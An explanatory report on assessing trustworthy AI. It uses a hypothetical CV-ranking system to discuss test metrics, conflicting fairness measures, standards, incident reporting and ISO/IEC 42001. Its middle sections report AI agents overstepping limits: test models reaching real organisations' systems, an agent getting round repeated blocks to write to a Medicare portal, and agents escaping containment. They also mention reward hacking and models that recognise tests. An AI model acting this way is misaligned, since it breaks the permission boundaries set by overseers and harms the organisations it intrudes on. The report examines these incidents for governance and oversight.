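To measure the ranker's validity, the provider must first decide what counts as a right answer. It might ask two experienced recruiters to read 1,000 past applications and mark each applicant as qualified or unqualified for the job. It then chooses a cut-off score above which the ranker recommends an interview, runs the applications through the ranker and counts the errors. These are either false positives (unqualified applicants whom the ranker recommends) or false negatives (qualified applicants whom it passes over).

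Three rates summarise the result:

- Sensitivity is the share of qualified applicants whom the software recommends.
- Precision is the share of recommended applicants who are qualified.
- The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends.

NIST asks for representative test cases, documentation of the test method, and attention to how well the results carry over beyond the training conditions. It also suggests breaking results down by data segment. A system with an overall sensitivity of 80% may have a sensitivity of only 50% for applicants over fifty.

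People make choices at every step. The two recruiters may share a prejudice, and the software then scores better for reproducing it. A higher cut-off saves the employer some wasted interviews but also rejects some qualified applicants. Someone must also decide what sensitivity is good enough, and NIST leaves both the choice of metrics and the exact thresholds to human judgement.

Other characteristics need different tests. For security, a tester can hide flattering text in CVs and see whether the scores rise. For explainability, a tester might show recruiters the software's explanations and ask them to predict how changing a CV would affect its score. Accountability is hard to quantify. A tester can check that the system keeps logs, but whether anyone reads them or answers a complaint depends on the organisation.

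### What 300 clean tests prove

If the tester hides flattering text in 300 CVs and no score rises, the test supports a weaker claim than a failure rate of zero.

Let *p* be the true probability that the trick works on a CV. If the tests are independent, the probability of 300 tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With *p* at 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So a system that fails once in a hundred times would still pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. To find the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

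(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

As a rule of thumb, when *n* independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. If a large employer receives 40,000 applications a year and every applicant tries the trick, it will work about 400 times at a 1% failure rate. Showing by testing alone that failures are rarer than this quickly becomes expensive, because a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without a failure and a limit of 0.01% about 30,000.

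The independence of the tests matters as much as their number. If the 300 CVs are 30 CVs in ten slightly different versions each, the evidence may be little stronger than that from 30 tests, and the upper limit rises to nearly 10%. The result also applies only to the kinds of trick and CV tested, so it does not cover an applicant who invents a new way of hiding text.

### Measures of fairness that conflict

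The provider now wants to show that the ranker is fair to two groups of applicants, A and B, with 1,000 people in each. In group A 50% are qualified, and in group B 30%. The provider has tried to make the ranker work equally well for both groups, and has succeeded on two measures. Precision is 75% in both groups, which means that 75% of the applicants the ranker recommends are qualified. Sensitivity is also 75% in both, which means that the ranker recommends 75% of qualified applicants.

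The false positive rates then follow by arithmetic.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified and recommended (75% of the qualified) | 375 | 225 |
| All recommended (so that 75% of them are qualified) | 500 | 300 |
| Unqualified but recommended | 125 | 75 |
| All unqualified | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 125/500 = 25% | 75/700 ≈ 10.7% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to get an interview as an unqualified applicant from group B. No bug in the software causes this. In general, if *q* is the share of a group that is qualified,

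false positive rate = sensitivity × (1 − precision)/precision × *q*/(1 − *q*).

If precision and sensitivity are the same in both groups, only the last factor differs, and it depends on the applicants. All the rates can be equal only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or in special cases, such as software that never recommends an unqualified applicant.

The provider can equalise the false positive rates, but precision will then differ between the groups. Raising the rate in group B to 25%, with sensitivity unchanged, means recommending 175 unqualified people rather than 75, and precision in that group drops to about 56%. Recruiters would soon notice that recommendations for B applicants were less dependable and might start to discount them. Lowering the rate in group A to 10.7% instead raises precision there to 87.5%, against 75% in group B, with much the same consequence.

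Which inequality is worse depends on what one thinks applicants are owed. One could argue that qualified applicants matter most, so equal sensitivity should take priority. Someone else might object to recommending 50% of group A but only 30% of group B. One could also reject the starting figures, because if the recruiters who marked the applications undervalued people in group B, the 30% is itself a product of bias. More testing cannot settle which inequality is worse, though it might help establish whether the recruiters' marks were biased.

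NIST accepts this limit. Analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values at stake. NIST asks only that the resolution be transparent and justifiable. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* draws a more political conclusion from the same mathematics. It argues that because statistical predictions cannot avoid every form of unfairness, "getting rid of bias" is not a sensible policy goal, and lawmakers should make publicly legitimated choices about which biases to accept.

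Protecting privacy can also conflict with explainability and accuracy. The most useful explanation for a rejected applicant might be a comparison with people who got an interview, but that could disclose those people's personal details. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy where data are sparse, and data are often sparsest for small minorities.

*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (Forster, Autischer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for job platforms that tries to make these choices visible. One test for bias in how the software extracts applicants' skills would swap gendered expressions in interview transcripts. The findings would be sorted into hard constraints, which stop a profile until someone corrects it, and soft constraints, which the system logs and takes into account later. Separate software agents for the candidate, the company and the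 regulator would then each rank the matches between candidates and jobs, and a voting rule would combine the rankings. An auditor could see which side lost out. But voting rules differ in the kinds of match they favour, as Forster and colleagues acknowledge, and somebody must also set the thresholds that trigger a correction. The design is an improvement because it lets others inspect these value judgements, but people still have to make them.

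### Why AI is hard to test to a standard

A standard for testing lifts works because two competent laboratories that follow it will get the same result. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why AI disrupts this arrangement.

Many AI systems produce partly random output. If the ranker uses a language model, the same CV may score 71 in the morning and 64 in the afternoon. Engineers can remove much of this variation by fixing the random numbers, the hardware and the software versions, but then they are often testing under conditions that don't exist in production. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. A laboratory might score each CV 20 times, count how often the recommendation changes, and report the variation along with the average. The standard would have to state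 how much variation is acceptable.

Results also depend heavily on data. A small shift in the kind of input can greatly reduce performance, so a system that does well on applications from engineers may do poorly on applications from nurses. Providers often train on data that others collected and documented incompletely. Requiring full control over all data would therefore rule out much legitimate development, but a standard that ignored data would miss a major cause of failure. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring more evidence as the risk grows.

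The conditions in which the software is used also drift, even between the provider's updates, as the employer advertises new kinds of job and applicants learn to write for the software. Repeating the whole test after each change could cost more than many providers can afford, so a workable standard has to specify what the provider monitors continuously, what it retests at intervals, and which changes require a formal reassessment.

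The tests are immature. Benchmarks, the shared sets of test questions that developers use to compare models, often reward a model for picking up superficial patterns, and a single score cannot capture something as dependent on context as bias. Developers may also have trained their models on the questions, deliberately or not. NIST has begun a programme that could help with this. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data. Some recent language models can also distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

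NIST is also moving away from uniform tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method that organisations can use to build evaluations around their own objectives. An employer could test the ranker on its own vacancies, which is much closer to what it needs to know. But results are harder to compare if every buyer designs its own test. An employer learns less from a provider's good result with another employer, and an authority that supervises hundreds of systems has no common measure.

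Bisconti and Galisai see a related limit in general AI standards, which can prescribe how to measure errors but not how many to tolerate, because that depends on the use. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be too high for software that supports medical diagnosis. They propose two layers, with general standards for methods and records, and sector profiles that set the thresholds. A recruitment profile, for instance, would have to set the largest acceptable gap in sensitivity between groups. The committee that writes the profile would then have to deal with the conflict between measures of fairness.

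Engineers also cannot explain the inner workings of many AI systems well enough to prove them safe, so they have to assemble a case from tests, statistics and argument. Bisconti and Galisai recommend assurance cases, documents that link each claim about a system to the evidence for it so that an assessor can challenge the steps. They claim that this lets outsiders compare systems, notice when one gets worse, and hold providers to their promises, but not that it solves AI safety.

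### An emotion recognition system and the Fraunhofer catalogue

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a study from Graz (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), applies one of the more detailed sets of criteria to a working system. The criteria come from the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire with six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors collect evidence for each criterion. The system tested is part of an art installation in which a webcam records a visitor's face during an interactive film, and the plot changes with the emotion the software detects. The AI Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk where it does not ban it.

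Nobody maintained the original software any longer, so the team rebuilt it and used the copy as a baseline. The model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right in about 54% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. But even when it was right, it gave the correct emotion a probability of only about 27%, which means it rated all four emotions almost equally likely. The training images carried no information on age, gender or ethnicity, so the team could not assess fairness until it had estimated these attributes with other software.

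The team then redesigned the model, added a third collection of faces, and trained on altered copies of the images that imitated bad lighting, blur and head coverings. These are the main results:

| Measure | Baseline | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% (the team's minimum was 60%) |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy for female and male faces | not assessed | 69.8% and 66.2% |
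| Largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups | not assessed | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | not assessed | 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues conclude that the improved model satisfies the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. The assessment was useful, since the team found faults that the existing documentation had not revealed and corrected several of them. However, the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so part of the gain may reflect easier pictures. The team also counts the model's higher confidence as an improvement, but if the confidence and accuracy figures cover the same predictions, a model that is on average 79% confident and 68% correct is overconfident. All the accuracy figures measure agreement with the labels in the datasets, and a person whose face is labelled "calm" may not have felt calm.

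The verdict on fairness also rests on judgement. The team considered a gap of nearly eight points between ethnic groups acceptable. It did not correct the poor result for people over 70, because it could find no more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art project, but the team writes that other uses would require a remedy before certification.

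The researchers assessed their own work and examined only two of the six dimensions. They rated other dimensions at the same medium level of risk but ran out of time to examine them. Forster and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the study, found the catalogue useful for organising an assessment but said it requires a lot of documentation.

Even full marks on all six dimensions would not make the system legally compliant. Fraunhofer finished the catalogue before the EU finished the AI Act, and the catalogue is not one of the Act's harmonised standards, which are European standards that give providers who follow them a presumption of compliance. Those standards were still incomplete when the team wrote. Filling in the questionnaire also does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act prescribes, which ends with the provider signing an EU declaration of conformity. Autischer and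 colleagues list what else a provider would need, including a quality management system, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the product after its release. Most of these requirements concern how the provider runs its business, so testing the model could not satisfy them.

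## Trustworthiness of the people and processes around a system

The expert group's 2019 Guidelines call for trustworthiness in "all actors and processes that are part of the system's socio-technical context", throughout the system's life cycle. This context is the people, organisations, rules and other technology around an AI system. For the applicant-ranking system, it includes the software company's engineers and sales staff, the recruiter, and whoever answers complaints.

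An actor is a person or organisation whose decisions affect how the system treats people. A process is a repeatable series of steps that actors follow, such as testing each new version before release.

An actor must be competent, honest and accountable to be trustworthy. A test engineer is competent if she knows how to compare error rates between groups, honest if she reports even the rates that make her employer look bad, and accountable if somebody can demand an explanation from her and act if it is inadequate. Outsiders also need checkable evidence of these qualities.

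A process can be designed to make dishonesty harder, although the process itself cannot be honest. A complaints procedure deserves trust if complaints reach, within a known time, someone with the power to change a decision, and leave a record that the complainant can obtain. It should also work when staff are busy or reluctant to hear complaints. Ryan's objection to calling machines trustworthy does not apply to the people and companies that run such a procedure.

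### The hiring system from purpose to retirement

*Presenting Trustworthy Assurance*, the Alan Turing Institute's guide to digital mental healthcare, divides an AI project into twelve activities, from planning to removing the system. The table below uses eight broader stages. None of the failures in its last column would change the ranker's test scores.

| Stage | Actor | Duty | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
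| Purpose | The provider's managers | Decide what the ranker should predict, and for which jobs | They define a good hire as someone who stays two years. The model predicts this well, but many mothers in the records left because their employer refused them part-time work. |
| Data | The provider's data team and the employers that supply records | Obtain the records lawfully and note their origin | Nobody tells past applicants that their CVs will train software. |
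| Development | Engineers and their managers | Record design choices and deal with warnings from staff | An engineer reports that postcodes influence the scores. Her manager closes the report unread. |
| Testing | The test team | Report every result | The team's report omits the two tests that the ranker failed. |
| Sale | The provider's sales staff and the employer's buyers | State, and ask, whose CVs the provider used for testing | The seller recommends the ranker for apprenticeships, although all the test CVs came from experienced workers. |
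| Use | The employer and its recruiter | Read the rankings critically and answer complaints | The employer gives the recruiter two hours for 400 applications, or 18 seconds each. |
| Update | The provider | Retest each version and tell employers what has changed | A new version with the same average scores rejects different people, and no employer knows about the change. |
| Retirement | The provider and the employer | Keep the records that people may still need and delete the rest | The employer deletes the logs, so a rejected applicant who sues has no evidence. |

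Many of these failures happen where one organisation hands over to another. In an example from an Alan Turing Institute guide, a healthcare provider wants to add emotion-detecting software to its video consultations. The developers never tested the software on people likely to have a mental illness, and neither side has asked patients whether they would accept it. The test results hold for the people tested but are little evidence of how well the software would work on the patients. The guide recommends that the buyer specify what evidence it needs and at what point it would abandon the project.

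In another example, a counselling service buys a ready-made speech recognition model, so another company has already carried out every stage from data collection to documentation. An employer that buys the ranker likewise cannot repeat those stages and has to judge them from what the provider shows it.

### Good and bad systems, good and bad processes

Even if the ranker and the processes around it are both good, some qualified applicants will still not get an interview. But such an applicant can complain, and then a person will read her CV and the provider will learn of the error.

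Suppose that a start-up releases a ranker without testing it on different groups or keeping logs. The training data happen to be balanced, and a researcher later finds no serious gap between men and women. The applicants got fair scores, but nobody at the start-up had reason to expect this. A few months later the engineers retrain the model on new data, and nothing in their process would stop them from releasing a biased version.

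A careful provider can also produce a bad system. Suppose it tests its ranker on 3,000 CVs, but very few list foreign degrees, so the team does not notice that the ranker undervalues them. After three weeks of use, the complaints show a pattern. The provider withdraws the version and tells its customers, and recruiters reread the rejected applications. But during those three weeks, applicants with foreign degrees did worse than they would have with the start-up's lucky ranker. A good process makes good systems more likely and helps end the harm from bad ones sooner, but an assessor who looked only at the process would have passed a system that was treating people unfairly.

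If both the system and the process are bad, the harm can continue for years, because nobody collects the evidence that would reveal it. An employer cannot tell this company from the lucky start-up, since neither can produce test results. The best argument for judging the process as well as the system is that, without records, nobody can tell a good system from a bad one until the damage is visible.

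### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, tests how well it can break into computer systems. In these tests, the model has to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. In four of them, models reached the internet and accessed the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, traces the first three to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

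Several processes had failed. Neither company had properly checked the connection beforehand or watched the logs while the tests ran, and the instructions put no limits on where a model could search. Anthropic admitted in an August follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company did not find it until August.

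In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had kept describing their surroundings as simulated. It revised this judgement in September after experiments on Claude Mythos 5, a model that had published malicious software in a public repository. Researchers restarted the model from points midway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Given clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the models had two faults, reasoning biased towards carrying on and recklessness in pursuing the task.

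The damage required failures in both the test environment and the models. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the same models had been tested in a properly sealed environment. Even with the open connection, there would have been little or no harm if the model had stopped at the first sign that a system was real. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models are better in this respect, but the outer protections are still necessary.

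The models' faults may have come partly from the training process. Anthropic rewards a model for completing tasks in practice environments, and in some of these the model can earn the reward by cheating. In the spring of 2026 the company froze changes to its environments and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such defects contributed to the incidents, but its investigation did not find a single root cause.

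An assessor would have missed the open connection by looking only at the models, and might have accepted the July explanation and left the models unchanged after looking only at the procedures.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching public spending on medicine. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese said that the agent had been blocked repeatedly and found a way around the blocks. It read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the files contained aggregated statistics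 and no individual's medical data.

The Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
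| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office | 92 |

The agent's involvement ended on the first day, and people decided everything that followed. No test of the agent could have revealed that its developer would wait at least 29 days between recording a breach and reporting it. Albanese objected to the delay and to the developer's decision to report the breach by emailing a public mailbox. Services Australia had set up that mailbox for security tip-offs, so the choice was less careless than it sounds. But a company whose own agent caused a breach has a greater duty to make sure the victim knows than a member of the public who notices a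 flaw.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the month before the breach, contains a section on critical safety incidents that covers investigation, response and external reporting. OpenAI would therefore have passed an audit that only checked for a written procedure.

The Australian agency neither provided nor deployed the agent, but its handling of the email affected how quickly the gap was closed. It also has a history of reporting data breaches late. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 of them, the agency took 50 days or more to notify the regulator after becoming aware of the breach.

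### How outsiders can check a claim

Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that outsiders could not tell which AI developers kept to their published principles. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. They recommended ten mechanisms to support such claims, including outside audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents between companies.

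The ranker's provider could claim that since March it has measured sensitivity by age and sex before every release, and has held back each version with a gap of more than five percentage points. Unlike "We take fairness seriously", this claim is verifiable, because an auditor can compare the list of releases with the test reports and see whether any version was released without one.

Larger claims need an argument as well as records, and an assurance case can supply that argument. In an example from the Alan Turing Institute, a team claims to respect privacy because its app collects as little data as possible. A reviewer could accept the evidence and still reject the argument, because even an app that collects no data can intrude on people by constantly sending them notifications.

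Such a review depends on access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has seen non-public material for its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2025) examined a report on sabotage, including the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. Readers of the public version could not have checked this themselves. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk may still be low. A reviewer that publishes an unfavourable conclusion gives outsiders some reason to believe its favourable ones. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the four cybersecurity incidents, with wide access to transcripts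 and permission for employees to share confidential information.

Self-declarations are weaker evidence. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI answers "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to help identify risks. The answer may well be true, but a company that files the reports away could give the same answer as one that reads each of them promptly.

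Investigators can learn more from incidents if the organisation has kept good logs. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require records that nobody can alter unnoticed, including the time, the model version and any outside tools the system used. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an agent's written reasoning and information about how it was trained can help to identify causes. The Anthropic case shows that investigators should treat written reasoning with caution. The company's July account relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read such reasoning, but the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

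Public incident reports let other companies learn from a failure. Anthropic searched its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OECD runs a public monitor of incidents and hazards, which covers this and related cases in *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). But the number of published incidents is a poor measure of safety, because ranking companies by it would penalise those that publish more. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 cases from public sources come from Anthropic's own reports on its models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post.

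Voluntary reporting also leaves a company free to say nothing. OpenAI agents took over a German wiki in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after the news agency Reuters revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them. The company had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the incident does not fit neatly into either category.

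Later in September OpenAI published a reporting framework and disclosed six more incidents. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, reports the company's view that decisions about how AI advances must rest on evidence that people outside the leading laboratories can examine. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the new process as a way to report safety issues internally. The public learns what an internal report contains only if someone decides to publish it.

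Article 73 of the AI Act will reduce that discretion by requiring providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Breaches of the law on fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so unlawful discrimination by the ranker could qualify.

Employees often know about a failure before anyone else. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) invites reports of AI safety concerns and lists retaliation as misconduct. If the employees' account to Reuters is right, the policy did not protect them from pressure later that year. An internal channel is weakest when the complaint concerns the executives who control it. Article 87 of the AI Act therefore extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, including those who report to an outside authority.

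### When an updated system becomes a new one

All this evidence concerns one version of a system, so someone has to decide whether it still applies after an update. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Roughly, this is a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment.

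Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, compares the question of whether a modified AI system is still the same system to the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose planks are all replaced. His main case is software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more elderly patients, and the provider retrains the model on new data for about a month. It also adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make other changes outside the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy remains stable, but doctors notice that the explanations for different patients have become so similar that they are useless in talks with families. The provider insists that it is still the system that passed the assessment, but many of the doctors disagree.

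Ferrario's answer has three parts:

- The function is what the system is for, such as sorting patients by priority.
- The trustworthiness profile is the list of commitments that the system must meet in its setting, for instance on accuracy, fairness and explanations.
- The trustworthiness level is a single measure of how well the system meets those commitments at a given time.

A system is the same at two times if all three are the same at both. In the hospital, the new fairness constraints and explanations changed the profile. Ferrario therefore concludes that the original system no longer exists, unless its documentation already allowed for such changes and its level stayed the same. Stable accuracy alone does not make it the same system, because accuracy is only one of the commitments.

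The trustworthiness level has a weakness. Suppose the provider rates the ranker from 0 to 1 on each of three commitments and combines the ratings with fixed weights.

| Commitment | Weight | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Equal treatment of groups | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Stability of scores | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Trustworthiness level | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

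The level is identical, so the system is the same by Ferrario's test, although it now treats groups much less equally. Using the lowest rating as the level would reveal the problem, since that rating falls from 0.80 to 0.70. Ferrario leaves the choice of formula open, but a provider that can choose the weights after seeing the results can make almost any update look harmless.

Taken literally, the test is also too strict about improvements. A repair that only makes treatment more equal changes the level, so it would create a new system and might require a costly reassessment. The provider could avoid much of this by stating in its first assessment that it will retrain the ranker every quarter and release a new version only if sensitivity has not fallen by more than two points in any group. Versions that meet this rule count as the same system. An employer who started using the ranker to choose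 staff for promotion would be giving it a new purpose, however good its scores.

A related problem arises when several copies are in use at the same time. The provider of the hospital software has licensed it to twelve institutions. Once one hospital's engineers have changed their copy, test results from that hospital may not apply to the other eleven. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for whether two copies count as the same, and mostly leaves the question to sector-specific rules and to standards. His example is two face-recognition systems for airports that share the same core models and are equally accurate, but one is faster and costs more. Whether they count as the same depends on whether speed is among the commitments, and the buyer should settle that before comparing prices.

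Ferrario offers auditors a way of thinking and does not claim that it is a validated procedure. He recommends that providers describe a system's purpose precisely enough to test, and that they report its trustworthiness in a standard form. An auditor could then at least see which commitment had changed.

### Does a notion this wide guide anyone?

If trustworthiness extends to every actor and process around a system, it seems to include the university that trained the engineers and the firm that supplies the electricity. A provider that reads the Guidelines this way learns only that everything matters. This is a fair criticism of the sentence in the Guidelines, because a list of all relevant actors does not specify what any of them should do.

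An organisation can use this notion if it starts from a particular harm. Bisconti and Galisai propose that a provider connect each hazard to a control, each control to a check, and each of these to someone responsible. In the hiring case, one hazard is that qualified applicants with low scores are rejected without anyone reading their CVs. As a control, the recruiter could read 20 randomly chosen rejected CVs for every vacancy. The log would record whether she opened them and how many applicants she moved up, and the head of recruitment would be responsible for the result. The organisation can leave out the electricity supplier, which has no part in this hazard.

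A notion of trustworthiness that covers only the system would miss hazards in how people use and supervise it. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of software that predicts when a machine will fail. The prediction has little direct effect. The risk comes from how operators interpret it, how they change the maintenance schedule, and whether they learn to ignore it after false alarms. They also warn that two authorities may each assume the other is supervising a particular control, a gap that more thorough software testing would not reveal.

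After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic turned a general wish for reliable partners into specific duties. Outside testers who work with unreleased models under reduced safeguards must confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, check that the task can be solved, state in the instructions what is off limits, and monitor the run so they can stop it. An inspector can check whether they have done each of these. Standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 apply a similar approach to whole organisations.

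But a list of hazards contains only what somebody has thought of. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits, so it had no control for that situation. To catch such cases, an organisation also needs people who look for hazards missing from the list and can report them without fear for their jobs. That duty is much vaguer than reading 20 CVs per vacancy, and an auditor will find it harder to check.

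## Standards for how an organisation works

A rule that the recruiter reads 20 rejected CVs for every vacancy protects applicants only if somebody still follows it after the recruiter who started it has left. Management system standards are meant to make such duties last. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. The standards set requirements for these arrangements, not for the product. The best known is ISO 9001, on quality. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of worldwide figures, reports 1,474,118 ISO 9001 certificates covering about 2.3 million sites.

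### What a management system standard requires

If the company that makes the applicant-ranking system sets up a management system, its managers write a policy and make a named person responsible for it. The policy might say that the ranker must not disadvantage applicants because of their age or sex. Staff then list what could go wrong and judge how serious each risk is. If a risk is too high, they choose a control (a measure that reduces it), such as comparing scores by age group before every release.

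Some months later an internal auditor, who must not audit her own work, picks a few releases, asks for the comparison reports and finds that one is missing. This is a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement. Besides running the comparison late, the company has to find out why nobody ran it and remove the cause. Perhaps the engineer who used to do the comparisons had changed jobs and nobody had taken over the task.

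An outside auditor does much the same work on a larger scale. She checks whether the company's arrangements meet the standard and whether staff follow them. If she is satisfied, the company gets a certificate for its management system. She may never have seen the ranker score a CV, and the certificate is not evidence that version 4.2 is accurate. It also stays valid a month later, when the company releases version 4.3, which nobody outside the company has examined.

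### ISO/IEC 42001 step by step

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it, including both the employer and the software company. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, after three clauses of preliminaries.

- **Context (clause 4).** The company works out which laws, customers and affected people matter to its use of AI, and decides which parts of its business the system will cover.
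- **Leadership (clause 5).** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Planning (clause 6).** The company assesses risks, chooses controls, sets objectives, and defines how it will assess the effects of its AI systems on people and society.
- **Support (clause 7).** It provides money, competent staff and controlled documents.
- **Operation (clause 8).** It carries out the plans, and repeats the assessments at set intervals and after significant changes.
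- **Performance evaluation (clause 9).** It monitors results, runs internal audits and has top management review the whole system.
- **Improvement (clause 10).** It corrects nonconformities and their causes.

Buyers usually give too little attention to the choice of scope in clause 4. A company that sells both a chatbot and the ranker can put the chatbot's development in scope, leave the ranker out, and still truthfully advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

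Clause 6 separates the risk assessment from the impact assessment. The risk assessment starts from what could help or hinder the company in reaching its objectives for AI. The impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, and the company has to take its results into account in the risk assessment. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on impact assessments. An assessor describes the system, its data, its intended uses and its foreseeable misuse, identifies who is affected, and records the likely benefits and harms and the planned responses. For the ranker, the assessor would have to record that it affects applicants as well as recruiters, and that people who took time off to care for a relative might lose interviews.

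AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online guide, recommends ISO/IEC 42005 as the working manual for impact assessments inside an ISO/IEC 42001 system. But ISO/IEC 42005 consists of guidance, so an auditor cannot certify anyone against it, and it does not set a threshold for unacceptable harm.

### The annex of controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls in nine areas. The examples in the table apply them to the ranker.

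| Area | Controls | Example for the ranker's provider |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools, computers and people that the ranker depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess and record the effects on applicants |
| Life cycle | 9 | Define tests before release and keep event logs afterwards |
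| Data | 5 | Record where the past applications came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Tell employers about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep the company's own use of AI within the intended purpose |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Settle who is responsible for what with the employer |

The company first determines which controls its risks call for, then checks the annex's 38 controls for any it has overlooked. It does not have to apply all 38, and it adds its own controls where the annex falls short. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which gives a reason for including or leaving out each control. Managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

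Two companies with the same certificate can therefore have different controls, and outsiders may not see the difference. 365agents, a vendor of AI voice agents, lets anyone download its certificate, but customers have to request the package that contains its statement of applicability, according to its help page *ISO/IEC 42001*. An employer choosing between two certified rankers should ask both providers for that document, because it shows what the auditors had to check.

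The controls are also brief. The one on testing requires the company to define and document its tests and the criteria for using them, but the company chooses both.

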